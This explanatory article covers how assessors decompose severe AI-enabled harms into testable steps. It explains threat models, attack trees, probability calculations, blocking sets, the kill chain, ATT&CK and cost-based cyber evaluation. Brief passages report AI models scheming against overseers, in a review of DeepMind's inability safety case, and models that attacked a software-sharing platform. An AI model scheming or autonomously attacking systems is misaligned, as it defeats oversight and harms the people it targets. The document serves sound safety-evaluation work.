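# Decomposing Harm Pathways into Testable Sub-Capabilities

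## Why severe harms are tested in parts

Decomposition means dividing the route to a severe harm into steps and testing whether an AI system can carry out each step or help a person do so. Assessors use it for harms that could kill many people or disable essential services: biological and chemical weapons, major cyberattacks, and AI systems that copy themselves beyond human control. They mostly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model and with what protections.

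A more direct test would be to give someone the model, let them attempt the harm and see how far they got. For a biological weapon, this would be a serious crime and would endanger the people the assessor wants to protect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to explain why developers such as Google DeepMind test parts of the process instead. An assessor can't let an amateur try to build a bioweapon with AI help, but can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test about part of the process. The paper also cites cost, which can rule out a complete trial even where ethics does not.

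Severe harms are also rare, so assessors have few past cases to measure against. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, recommends studying past disasters such as the Morris worm and NotPetya. These self-spreading programs struck in 1988 and 2017, and neither attack involved a modern AI model. Better data would come only after the harm had happened. Shah and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for this situation, in which developers have to prepare protections before anyone has clear evidence of the capabilities that would make them necessary.

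Even if an attack were completed, it would be hard to tell how much the model contributed, because success would also depend on the attacker's skill and money, the equipment, the target's defences and luck. Meta's safety policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes the pathway to a catastrophe as "often extremely complex, involving numerous external elements beyond the frontier AI model". An attack might fail despite excellent help from a model because the attacker was unskilled, or succeed because the attacker was skilled enough not to need help. An assessor who tests a single step can hold most of these other factors fixed.

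### From threat model to score

Suppose an office's file server holds a confidential price list. A temporary worker with an ordinary login, no training in computer security, and an AI system that can run commands on a computer wants to copy the list and pass it to a competitor. This is a *threat model*, a stated account of who could cause a harm with an AI system, by what steps, and against whom. It doesn't yet include the steps, but the description of the actor already helps show how hard the theft would be. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write down which tools, skills and resources an attack would need and how capable the attacker is. If the actor were the office's network administrator instead, most of the difficulty would disappear, because the administrator knows where the file is and can open it.

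The temp must still find out which machine and folder hold the list, gain read access to it, and get a copy out of the network. This sequence is a *harm pathway*, a single series of steps that leads from an actor's intention, or from a system's behaviour, to a harm. He could gain access with a colleague's password or through a fault in the server's software, so the same threat model contains more than one pathway. Assessors draw trees to keep track of the alternatives.

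Each step requires a *sub-capability*, an ability that an assessor can test separately, such as finding a file on an unfamiliar network. "Gaining permission" is too broad to test because it covers different kinds of work, such as obtaining a password and exploiting a software fault. The assessor therefore divides it again, stopping when each part is a *leaf*, a step for which somebody can write a task. Finding the file is already a leaf.

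To write that task, the assessor builds a cyber range, a simulated network on which attacks can run safely. She puts a dummy price list on one of its machines, gives the AI system the temp's ordinary login and asks it to report where the list is. This is a *proxy task*, a task whose result the assessor takes as evidence about a step of a pathway. A quiz on how offices store their files would also be a proxy task and much easier to set up, but a model could answer every question and still fail to find a file on actual machines. The score is the share of repeated runs in which the system reports the right location. It measures performance on one leaf, on one small artificial network, so any conclusion about the real price list is an inference from that score.

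The score does not measure whether the AI system made a difference. The temp might have found the file alone after an hour of clicking through folders. *Uplift* is how much better an actor does with the AI system than with the other resources available. To measure it, the assessor could recruit people who resemble the temp, give half of them the AI system and the other half only a search engine, and compare how many in each group succeed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* lists such studies under controlled trials, the term used in medicine. Shah and colleagues find them most useful where other proxy tasks give little idea of how much the model would help a given actor. A system that cannot navigate the network on its own may still be good at telling a person where to look.

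Cyber assessors need both kinds of result. According to the Frontier Model Forum, company policies on cyber risk mostly depend on two questions: whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out a whole attack without human intervention. The first question is about uplift, while a test of the AI system alone helps answer the second. The Forum acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of "significantly", so each company uses its own judgement.

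### The decision at the start of the chain

The office example began with a threat, but in practice assessors should begin one step earlier, with the decision the test will inform. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through a hypothetical case that starts this way. A decision-maker has to allow or refuse the deployment of an AI system, and worries that it could enable software developers with no security background to attack critical infrastructure. Experts will read the results. The decision covers the coming year and one jurisdiction, and those limits save work, since a state without nuclear plants needs no nuclear scenario.

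The decision-maker then narrows the threat to insiders, developers whom the infrastructure operators employ. General programming skill drops out of the tests because these people have it. So does research on the target from outside, because they already know the place and would probably act from within its network. What remains is lateral movement, the ability to get from one machine to another inside a network, while still being able to run malicious code. (Gekker and colleagues reserve "threat model" for the broad category of danger and use "risk scenario" for a concrete version with a type of target and a time frame. Other authors put both under the first term.)

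Before anyone writes tasks, the assessor needs a threshold, the level at which the ability becomes dangerous. In the worked example, the threshold is code that moves through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server, in 10% of attempts. The assessor can adapt the test to the security products that certification rules in that state require. The 10% is an assumption, and nothing earlier in the chain favors it over 5% or 20%. Gekker and colleagues don't give a formula for the threshold, but they say it should be reasonably easy to measure and correspond closely to the threat, and that experts who look at the results should be able to agree whether the model has crossed it. They also want the threshold settled before testing starts. That seems right, because a company whose model has just scored 12% has an obvious motive to argue that the threshold should be 15%.

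All this advice comes from practitioners at Pattern Labs, a firm that builds such tests. They leave experimental validation of their guidelines to future work.

### Where the tools came from

Dividing a disaster into steps is a much older practice than frontier AI. In the early 1960s, engineers at Bell Laboratories working on the launch controls of the American Minuteman missile devised the fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Computer security specialists adapted the idea to deliberate attacks in the 1990s. Edward Amoroso described "threat trees" in 1994, and Bruce Schneier's work on attack trees followed in 1998, with the attacker's goal at the root and the means of reaching it at the leaves. In 2011, researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin published the cyber kill chain, which divides an intrusion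 into successive stages. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began ATT&CK in 2013 as a catalogue of the aims and methods of real attackers. AI assessors have adopted much of this work. The Frontier Model Forum lists the kill chain, ATT&CK and STRIDE, Microsoft's 1999 classification of threats, among the frameworks on which AI cyber threat models often draw. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calls for Meta to identify the individual steps of its pathways more precisely, and suggests fault trees as one way to do so.

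### Who uses decomposed tests, and for which decisions

Developers are the main users of these tests. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published frontier safety frameworks, policies in which a company names dangerous capabilities in advance and commits to certain responses if a model has them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how testing can inform those responses. A developer may first compare the new model with an earlier one that it judged safe. If the new model is clearly weaker, testing can stop there. Otherwise the developer tests whether the model would remove the obstacles that experts believe hold attackers back. If no obstacle remains, it can simulate a substantial part of the pathway by having novices attempt a core sequence of steps in combination, with and without the model. The Forum says that developers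 may run the different kinds of test in parallel rather than in this order. The results inform decisions about safeguards, deployment and further development.

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows how much can depend on such tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, the model's preliminary evaluation results were strong enough that the company could not rule out the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model before deployment. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold. The company defines that threshold by abilities, mainly finding unknown security flaws and developing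 ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, so it could make this decision without waiting for an attack. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the policy behind the decision, after other OpenAI models attacked a platform for sharing AI software.

Governments both test and regulate AI models. Bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test frontier models, often before release, and advise ministers and developers on what they find. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and assess systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out the procedure. Its commitments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of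 Practice Explorer*, resemble the chain in the office example. A company that signs agrees to identify the risks, develop scenarios for each, evaluate the model, model and estimate the risk, and then decide whether to continue developing, selling or using the model.

Some independent evaluators check a developer's reasoning as well as its test scores. One group reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, which roughly means pursuing its own aims while hiding them from its overseers. DeepMind's threat model was based on the theory that a model needs two abilities to cause severe harm, stealth and awareness of its own situation. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the group recommends that outsiders draw up their own harm pathways and compare them with the developer's. The group's list included severe harm through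 ordinary unreliability, which would seem to need neither ability, so no score on a stealth test would have revealed it.

### Two claims that a test can serve

If the AI system finds the dummy price list on most runs, the assessor can claim that the system can do this step, at least on a network like the one in the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe such a success as a lower bound on what the system can do, and how far the ability carries over to other settings remains uncertain.

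Developers often want to make a different claim, that *the model cannot enable this harm*. This claim covers every pathway in the threat model and needs more evidence than the first. Developers make it in an inability safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe because it lacks the necessary capabilities. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how to structure such a case for cyberattacks. The developer breaks the main claim into narrower ones, derives proxy tasks from the risk models, and ties each claim to test results. In the earlier *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart list assumptions behind any such argument: that the assessors have considered all the relevant threats, that their proxy tasks adequately represent the real ones, and that they have elicited the model's best performance.

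## How AND/OR trees represent alternative routes to harm

The temp in the office example can get into the file server in either of two ways, but he must also both find the price list and get a copy out. An AND/OR tree is a diagram that distinguishes alternative steps from steps that are all required. The actor's final goal is the root, at the top, and the steps that lead to it branch out below, down to the leaves. A goal that needs all the steps directly beneath it is an *AND node*, and a goal that needs any one of them is an *OR node*.

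Attack trees are AND/OR trees. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that he can open it easily later. Any one of these is enough, so the root is an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop on the owner. This is an AND node because the thief has to listen to a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it.

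The analyst then gives each leaf a value and works upward. If the values are "possible" and "impossible", an OR node is possible if any of its children is, and an AND node only if all of them are. With Schneier's made-up values, the only possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. The values can also be costs, in which case an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, and an AND node as much as all its children together.

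Schneier used the costs to evaluate a defence. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If his employer paid him enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because the thief would switch from bribery to threats and, Schneier presumes, hire thugs to make them.

Different attackers may take different routes through the same tree. Organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison, whereas Schneier's "bored graduate students" usually won't try bribery or blackmail. The analyst therefore still needs the threat model's description of the actor to judge which branches that actor could and would take.

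### A tree as a list of attacks

Schneier explained attack trees through examples and gave no formal definition. Mantel and Probst (2019) recall that researchers criticised the resulting ambiguity, but they consider the criticism outdated because later papers have supplied definitions. In *Foundations of Attack Trees*, Mauw and Oostdijk (2005) proposed that a tree's meaning is only the list of attacks it contains, where an attack is a collection of leaves. The list is built from the leaves up. Each leaf is an attack with one step. An OR node has all the attacks of its children. An AND node joins one attack from each child into a longer attack, and has one such attack for every possible combination.

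In one example tree, the goal is a free lunch. One branch is to order a meal and leave without paying. The diner can leave through the bathroom window or just run, so that branch contains two attacks, and the whole tree contains six. Two trees that look different are equivalent if they produce the same list of attacks, so two assessors who have drawn the same threat differently can check whether they really disagree.

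Mauw and Oostdijk also showed when calculating upward from the leaves, as Schneier did, gives the same result as listing every attack first. The main condition is that the AND rule distributes over the OR rule, as multiplication does over addition. Costs meet this condition. For example, if a thief needs a $5 torch and the cheaper of two tools, the total is the same whether he adds the $5 before or after choosing the tool.

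### Working out the chances

The rules are different for calculating the chance that an attack succeeds. They are simplest if the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one step doesn't change the chance of success at another.

| Node | What the actor needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Every step succeeds | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ |
| OR, all alternatives open | At least one alternative succeeds | 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ) |
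| Exclusive choice | The one alternative he tries succeeds | The largest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ |

At an OR node, the actor misses the goal only if every alternative fails, so his chance of success is 1 minus the product of the alternatives' chances of failure. An *exclusive choice* is an OR node at which the actor can try only one alternative, for example because a failed attempt sets off an alarm or he has money for only one method. He then does best to pick the alternative most likely to succeed, so his chance of success is the maximum of the alternatives' chances. If he doesn't know which that is and picks at random, his chance is the average, which is lower. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use all three kinds of node in cyber risk models from the research organisation SaferAI, and call the third CHOICE.

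The third rule is less useful in fault trees, since valves and switches don't choose how to fail. An attacker can choose whether to try one alternative or several, and that choice can depend on what each attempt costs. In *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, Jürgenson and Willemson objected to an earlier model in which the attacker always picked exactly one child of an OR node. In their example, the attacker needs C and at least one of A and B to win a prize worth 10,000. Each attempt has a 0.8 chance of success and costs him 1,100 in expenses and expected penalties. If he tries only A and C, his chance of success is 0.64 and his expected gain is 4,200. Trying B as well raises his chance to 0.768 and his expected gain to 4,380, because it adds 1,280 to his expected winnings and costs 1,100. If B cost more than 1,280, he would skip it, and the OR node would behave like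 an exclusive choice even though he could try both.

The office example as a tree, with invented chances at the leaves:

- Get the price list out of the office (AND)
  - Get into the file server (OR)
    - Use stolen credentials, such as a colleague's password: 0.3
    - Exploit a software flaw: 0.2
  - Find the file: 0.8
  - Remove a copy from the network: 0.5

If the temp can try both ways in, his chance of getting into the server is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. Multiplying by 0.8 and 0.5 for the remaining steps gives an overall chance of 0.176. If he can try only one, he uses the password, and his overall chance is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12.

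Suppose an AI system makes him better at exploiting software flaws, raising his chance on that leaf from 0.2 to 0.3. If he can try both ways in, his overall chance rises to 0.204. If he can try only one, it stays at 0.12, because the flaw is now only as likely to work as the password. If a better AI system raises the leaf to 0.6, his overall chance is 0.288 with both ways in and 0.24 with one.

The next table compares this with improvements of the same size elsewhere in the tree.

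| Change at one leaf | Overall chance, both entries open | Overall chance, only one entry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.176 | 0.120 |
| Stolen credentials, 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.208 | 0.160 |
| Software flaw, 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.204 | 0.120 |
| Software flaw, 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.288 | 0.240 |
| Finding the file, 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.198 | 0.135 |
| Removing a copy, 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.211 | 0.144 |

The significance of a test result therefore depends on the node above the leaf. An assessor who learns that an AI system adds ten percentage points at the software-flaw step can't tell how much those points add to the overall danger until she knows whether a failed attempt would lock the temp out. If it would, she may see one model after another improve on the test with no change in that danger, and could mistake this for evidence that the skill doesn't matter. But once the leaf's probability passes 0.3, each further point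 adds more to the danger than it would if the temp could try both entries.

Under an AND node, the other steps limit how much a high score on one step can raise the chance of harm. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) gives a small tree for obtaining someone's PIN. A thief can steal the notebook that contains it, with a 0.07 chance of success, or carry out a two-step attack on encrypted transactions, whose steps have chances of 0.95 and 0.01. The two-step attack has a 0.0095 chance of success, so stealing the notebook is the best single attack. An AI system that raised the 0.95 to certainty would score very well on a test of that step but would add only 0.0005 to the chance that the two-step attack succeeds.

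### Routes and blocking sets

A *route* is a smallest set of leaves that together suffice for the final goal. "Smallest" means that the actor can't drop any of them and still succeed, though one route can be longer than another. The office tree has two:

- stolen credentials, finding the file, removing a copy
- software flaw, finding the file, removing a copy

A *blocking set* is a set of leaves whose failure stops every route. Leaving out sets that contain more than they need, the office tree has three:

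- finding the file
- removing a copy
- stolen credentials and software flaw together

The fault-tree term "cut set" is confusing because a cut set causes a failure rather than stopping it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a minimal cut set as the smallest combination of component failures that will bring about the failure of the whole system. In an attack tree, the attacker's successes take the place of component failures, so a minimal cut set is what this reference calls a route. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly calls minimal cut sets "critical failure pathways". The fault-tree term for a blocking set is "path set". *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the American nuclear regulator's manual, covers how to find both kinds of set.

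An analyst can list routes and blocking sets without assigning probabilities, which helps when figures are scarce or unwelcome. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) says that a calculation once gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success. The result discouraged the agency from further quantitative risk analysis, and it relied on qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

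An attack with five necessary steps and four ways of doing each has 20 leaves and 4^5 = 1,024 routes, but only five smallest blocking sets, one for each step. One workable route is enough to show that the harm is possible, but to show that it isn't, an assessor would have to rule out all 1,024 routes or establish failure on every leaf of one blocking set. Developers who argue that a model is unable to cause a harm therefore look for blocking sets.

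Tests seldom establish complete failure, but a low chance of success on a blocking set still limits the overall chance, which can't be higher than the sum of the chances at the set's leaves. If the temp succeeds in removing a copy only 5% of the time, his overall chance is at most 5%, however good he becomes at everything else. This limit holds even when the steps are not independent, because he cannot reach the goal without succeeding on at least one leaf of the set.

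The same sets matter to a defender who wants to stop the theft at the lowest cost. Suppose it costs 5 to make the file impossible to find and 10 to secure any other leaf. Hiding the file stops both routes, so the minimum cost is 5. But an analyst who listed the routes, chose the cheapest defence for each and added up the costs would get 10, because that counts hiding the file twice. Mauw and Oostdijk give the cost of defending against all attacks as their example of a quantity that seems sensible at first but fails the distributivity condition.

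### Substitutes

The tree so far has one way of removing a copy. Even if the AI system fails at it in every test, the temp can open the price list on his screen and photograph it with his phone. A *substitute* is another way to get a step done: a different method, a hired expert, a purchased service or another AI model. In the tree, a substitute turns a leaf into an OR node. "Remove a copy" becomes "the AI system sends it out, or the temp photographs it, or he pays somebody who knows how to do it", and the assessor has tested only the first of these.

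For this reason, a model's failure on one OR branch is weak evidence that the harm is blocked. Suppose testing proves that the AI system can't help the temp exploit software flaws, and that he has no chance of doing so without it. The leaf falls from 0.2 to 0, but the overall chance of theft falls only from 0.176 to 0.12, because he still has the password. The AI system's failure blocks the theft only if the leaf belongs to a blocking set whose other leaves also fail, even when the temp uses methods that involve no AI.

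Schneier made a similar point about PGP, a program for encrypting email. People worried about whether to use encryption keys of 1,024 or 2,048 bits. But his tree for reading an encrypted message also included recording the keyboard, capturing the screen and altering the program on the victim's computer, all of which were much easier than breaking the encryption. Doubling the key length made an attack harder that no sensible attacker would use anyway. Testing whether an AI system could break the 1,024-bit key would also have missed the easier routes.

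Substitutes also reduce how much uplift an assessor can infer from a model's success. Suppose the temp has a friend in the IT department who would let him into the server nine times out of ten. This third route brings his overall chance without AI to about 0.378. If an AI system raises the software-flaw leaf from 0.2 to 0.6, the total becomes 0.389, a gain of about 0.011. Without the friend, the same improvement would raise the total by 0.112. The AI system is equally skilled in both cases, but it gives the temp far less uplift when he already has a good alternative. An assessor who leaves out the non-AI branches will therefore tend to overstate the difference the model makes and understate the danger that exists without it.

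How many alternatives to include in the tree is a matter of judgement, because almost any step has a substitute for somebody with enough money. The limit depends on how the actor is described. A temp with a phone can photograph a screen but may not be able to afford a professional hacker, whereas hiring one belongs in the tree if the actor is a criminal group.

### Where a plain tree goes wrong

Multiplying chances along an AND node is only correct if the steps are independent, which Jürgenson and Willemson state as an assumption at the outset. Real steps often depend on a common cause. Suppose half of all offices are careless about security and half are careful. In a careless office, the temp has a 0.7 chance of getting into the server and a 0.9 chance of removing a copy. In a careful one, the chances are 0.18 and 0.1. These average to the same 0.44 and 0.5 as before, and with a 0.8 chance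 of finding the file in either kind of office, multiplying the averages gives 0.176. But calculating the result for each kind of office and then averaging gives 0.259, which is nearly 50% higher. An assessor who tests each step on its own set of networks and multiplies the average scores will miss this difference.

When successes tend to occur together, the chance of success at an AND node is higher than the product of its steps' separate probabilities. The chance at an OR node is lower than it would be if the alternatives were independent, because the second tends to fail in the same places as the first. If a software flaw worked only in offices where a stolen password also worked, having both would be no better than having the password alone.

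Analysts usually handle dependent steps with a *Bayesian network*. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines it as a graphical model that represents and quantifies probabilistic relationships among a set of variables. The analyst can give "remove a copy" one probability for careless offices and another for careful ones. This requires more estimates, since a step that depends on three earlier yes-or-no outcomes needs eight probabilities where an independent step needs one. Murray and colleagues represent their models as Bayesian networks, and decided against full attack trees partly because those would require too many expert estimates.

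A second difficulty arises when one step serves two purposes. The colleague's password might open both the file server and the email account from which the temp could send the list out. Mauw and Oostdijk allow such a node to have several parents, but a simple bottom-up calculation can then count it twice. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show the error with three leaves. In the office version, the temp needs a way in, either the flaw at a cost of 3 or the password at 2, and a way out, either the password at 2 or some other channel at 4. The bottom-up calculation uses the password both times and gives a total of 4. The correct total is 2, because he only has to steal the password once.

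An analyst who lists the routes first can make the same mistake with probabilities, even in the original office tree. The two routes have chances of 0.12 and 0.08, and applying the OR formula as if they were independent gives about 0.190. That is too high because both routes include finding the file and removing a copy, so if the temp fails at either step, both routes fail. The tree calculation avoids this mistake because each leaf appears in it only once.

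Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues handle shared steps by converting the tree into a *binary decision diagram*. Each node in the diagram represents a leaf of the tree, with one branch for attacks that include that step and another for attacks that don't. Branches merge where the rest of the problem is the same, and no path includes a leaf more than once. The diagram can grow exponentially with the number of leaves. They prove that finding even the smallest successful attack is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that is always fast, so no method can be expected to avoid such growth in every case. They report that the diagrams are compact in practice. The simple upward rule still works with shared steps for some quantities, such as the minimum skill an attack requires, because a thief who needs the same skill twice doesn't have to be more skilled.

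Plain AND nodes also don't record the order of their steps. In the office, the temp must find the list before he can remove it, but the tree would look the same if he could do these in reverse. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) formalizes the *sequential AND*, a node whose steps must succeed in a fixed order. In its example, an attacker wants full control of a file server. On one branch, she has to gain an ordinary user's privileges before she can exploit a further flaw to become administrator. On the other, she can exploit flaws in two components in either order, so an ordinary AND node is enough.

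The order of independent steps doesn't affect the product of their probabilities, but it does affect how long the attack takes. If the temp needs three hours to get in, one to find the file and two to remove it, the attack takes six hours in sequence. If steps of those lengths had no required order, three people working at the same time could finish in three hours. The analyst also uses the order to decide which step's probability should be conditional on another's. Trees with both ordered and shared steps are harder to analyze, and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues left an efficient method for them as an open problem.

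Intruders also go back and repeat steps. The temp might break into one machine, find that the list isn't there, and use what he has learned to break into the next. A tree can't contain such a loop, because no step can be its own ancestor. Mauw and Oostdijk exclude cycles and leave them for later work. If the number of repeats is limited, an analyst can write each one as another child of an OR node. If three independent attempts at the software flaw each have a 0.2 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.488. The attempts may well not be independent, though, because a temp who fails once because he doesn't understand the flaw will probably fail again for the same reason.

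An *attack graph* suits open-ended movement around a network better than an attack tree does. Its points can stand for situations the attacker has reached, such as control of a particular machine, and its arrows for the actions that lead from one to another, so an arrow can lead back to an earlier point. Jhawar and colleagues set attack graphs aside as a separate approach because their arrows show what comes next, whereas the lines of an attack tree show how a goal divides into parts. Switching to a graph lets an analyst represent loops but makes it somewhat less clear why each step is there.

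None of these extensions accounts for a branch that nobody thought of. A missing alternative makes the calculated chance too low, and a missing necessary step makes it too high. If the office tree lacks a third way into the server that works half the time, the true overall chance is 0.288, the same as if an AI system had tripled the temp's chance of success with software flaws. A missing alternative can also make a blocking set ineffective. If somebody printed the price list and left it on the copier, the temp needs no access to the server, and failing at every leaf in the tree would not stop him.

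Schneier's remedy was to have another person add to the tree and to repeat this, possibly over several months, though he conceded that "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack". The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming argument advised starting from scratch, which is a little stricter, because someone given a finished tree may well extend its branches without questioning the root.

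## Cyber attack stages as a frame for AI tests

Assessors worried about missing branches can borrow from defenders, who have spent years recording how real intrusions unfold. The kill chain and ATT&CK, both on the Frontier Model Forum's list, are the natural starting points. Defenders made these frameworks for their own use, and some of the frameworks' logic fails when assessors are testing an attacker's tool.

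### The kill chain

The kill chain of Eric Hutchins, Michael Cloppert and Rohan Amin is a *stage model*, which divides a pathway into broad phases, usually in rough order of time. Suppose an outsider with no login wants the office's price list. His attack has seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: he studies the office, its staff and its software.
2. Weaponization: he prepares a malicious program or document.
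3. Delivery: he gets it to the office, for example by email.
4. Exploitation: the malicious code runs, because of a software flaw or an employee's mistake.
5. Installation: he establishes a foothold that will last.
6. Command and control: he opens a channel for sending instructions to the machine he has compromised.
7. Actions on objectives: he does what he came for, which here means finding the price list and copying it.

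The chain is useful to a defender because the attacker needs every stage. Security staff can stop the theft by blocking the email or cutting the channel, however well the earlier stages went. As a tree, the chain is a sequential AND with seven steps, so each stage is a blocking set by itself, and the defender can look for the one that is easiest to interrupt.

The stages are uneven in detail. Six of them cover how the outsider gets in and keeps control, while the seventh, "actions on objectives", covers everything he does afterwards. The temp already had a login, so most of his theft would fall into that one stage.

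### ATT&CK

ATT&CK gives more detail about what happens inside a network. Its matrix has a column for each *tactic*, which is an attacker's immediate aim, and each column lists *techniques*, which are specific methods of achieving that aim. For example, phishing is a technique for the tactic Initial Access, and its sub-techniques include phishing by attachment and phishing by link.

The current version of the matrix for company networks, version 20, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. The tactics are Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Stealth, Defense Impairment, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, Command and Control, Exfiltration and Impact. Studies from before April 2026 mention 14 tactics, because MITRE split Defense Evasion into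 Stealth and Defense Impairment that month. An old score for "defense evasion" therefore has no exact equivalent among the new scores, and an assessor would have to sort the individual tasks again to compare them.

One technique can serve several tactics. Rees's study guide *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* lists using a valid account under Initial Access, Persistence, Privilege Escalation and Stealth. The colleague's password in the office example gives access to a valid account, so an assessor who averaged scores over tactics could count one test of this technique four times.

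ATT&CK has no AND or OR nodes. An attacker may skip a whole tactic, and the matrix doesn't show which techniques make others possible. An assessor can use the matrix to check a tree for missing branches, but she has to supply the tree's structure herself.

### What changes when the attacker's tool is under test

A defender only has to stop one stage of an attack, but an AI system that fails at one stage could still be harmful, because the attacker may have a substitute for that stage, such as purchased malware.

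ATT&CK lists techniques that somebody has observed, whether or not they are difficult. A technique may be common because it is easy, in which case an AI system that performs it gives attackers little extra help. Defenders care about frequency because they want to know what to expect. Assessors also need to know how hard each stage is for an attacker without AI, and how much easier AI makes it.

Stage names also don't specify where a task starts and ends. "Reconnaissance" could mean reading an organisation's public website or mapping its network from a machine inside it, so two laboratories can both report a reconnaissance score after measuring different abilities. For the insiders in Gekker and colleagues' worked example, only the mapping would matter.

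Defenders also have trouble using the results. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind give the example of a model that scores highly on reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program functions. A company's security staff can't tell from that score whether to spend money on making their own programs harder to analyse. The team proposes expressing test results as changes in an attacker's costs at each stage of an attack.

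### Google DeepMind's framework

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of frontier AI in cyberattacks is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare skills. They compare their method to measuring inflation. They assemble a basket of typical attacks, track how much the attacks cost to carry out as models improve, and update the basket when attackers change their habits.

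The team analysed over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, along with databases of past incidents. It then chose seven attack archetypes that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial-of-service attacks, the interception of traffic between two parties, two kinds of attack on websites (SQL injection and cross-site scripting), and zero-day attacks, which exploit previously unknown software flaws. The 12,000 records are of attempts, which may not have succeeded. They show what attackers hoped an AI model could do for them, so they are a poor guide to uses that nobody had yet thought of.

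The team then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for attackers. It drew on records of investigated breaches and a survey of ten offensive security experts at Google. The experts estimated the cost of repeating thirteen major attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each stage, they gave the working days that a Google cyber expert of median skill would need without AI, plus direct expenses. The team converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

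| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.94% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% |

The shares add up to roughly 100%, so they appear to be averages over all thirteen attacks. By these figures, an AI system that halved the cost of weaponization would save an attacker about 18% on average, while one that made installation free would save about 3%. With only thirteen attacks, though, a single case can change an average a lot. Including SolarWinds raises the average cost of actions on objectives from $16,500 to $525,000.

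A more serious problem is that the estimates describe a professional's work. An amateur might never complete a stage that a Google expert finishes in a week, and he wouldn't necessarily get stuck where the expert spends the most time. The Frontier Model Forum notes that most companies' cyber thresholds concern attackers with little skill. For those attackers, the survey may identify the wrong stages.

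Network defenders see little of weaponization, because attackers do it on their own machines, but an AI company can see it if attackers ask its model for help. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Of these, 574 (69%) had used the company's Claude models to develop capabilities, mostly malware, while only 54 had used them for lateral movement. This fits the experts' view that preparation takes most of the effort, though attackers may have asked for code simply because models were good at writing it.

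In the second half of the year that Guru and colleagues studied, capability development was 12% less frequent than in the first half, and account discovery, which usually happens inside a network, was 8.9% more frequent. The DeepMind benchmark weights techniques by how common they are in real attacks, and such weights need regular revision because these frequencies can change.

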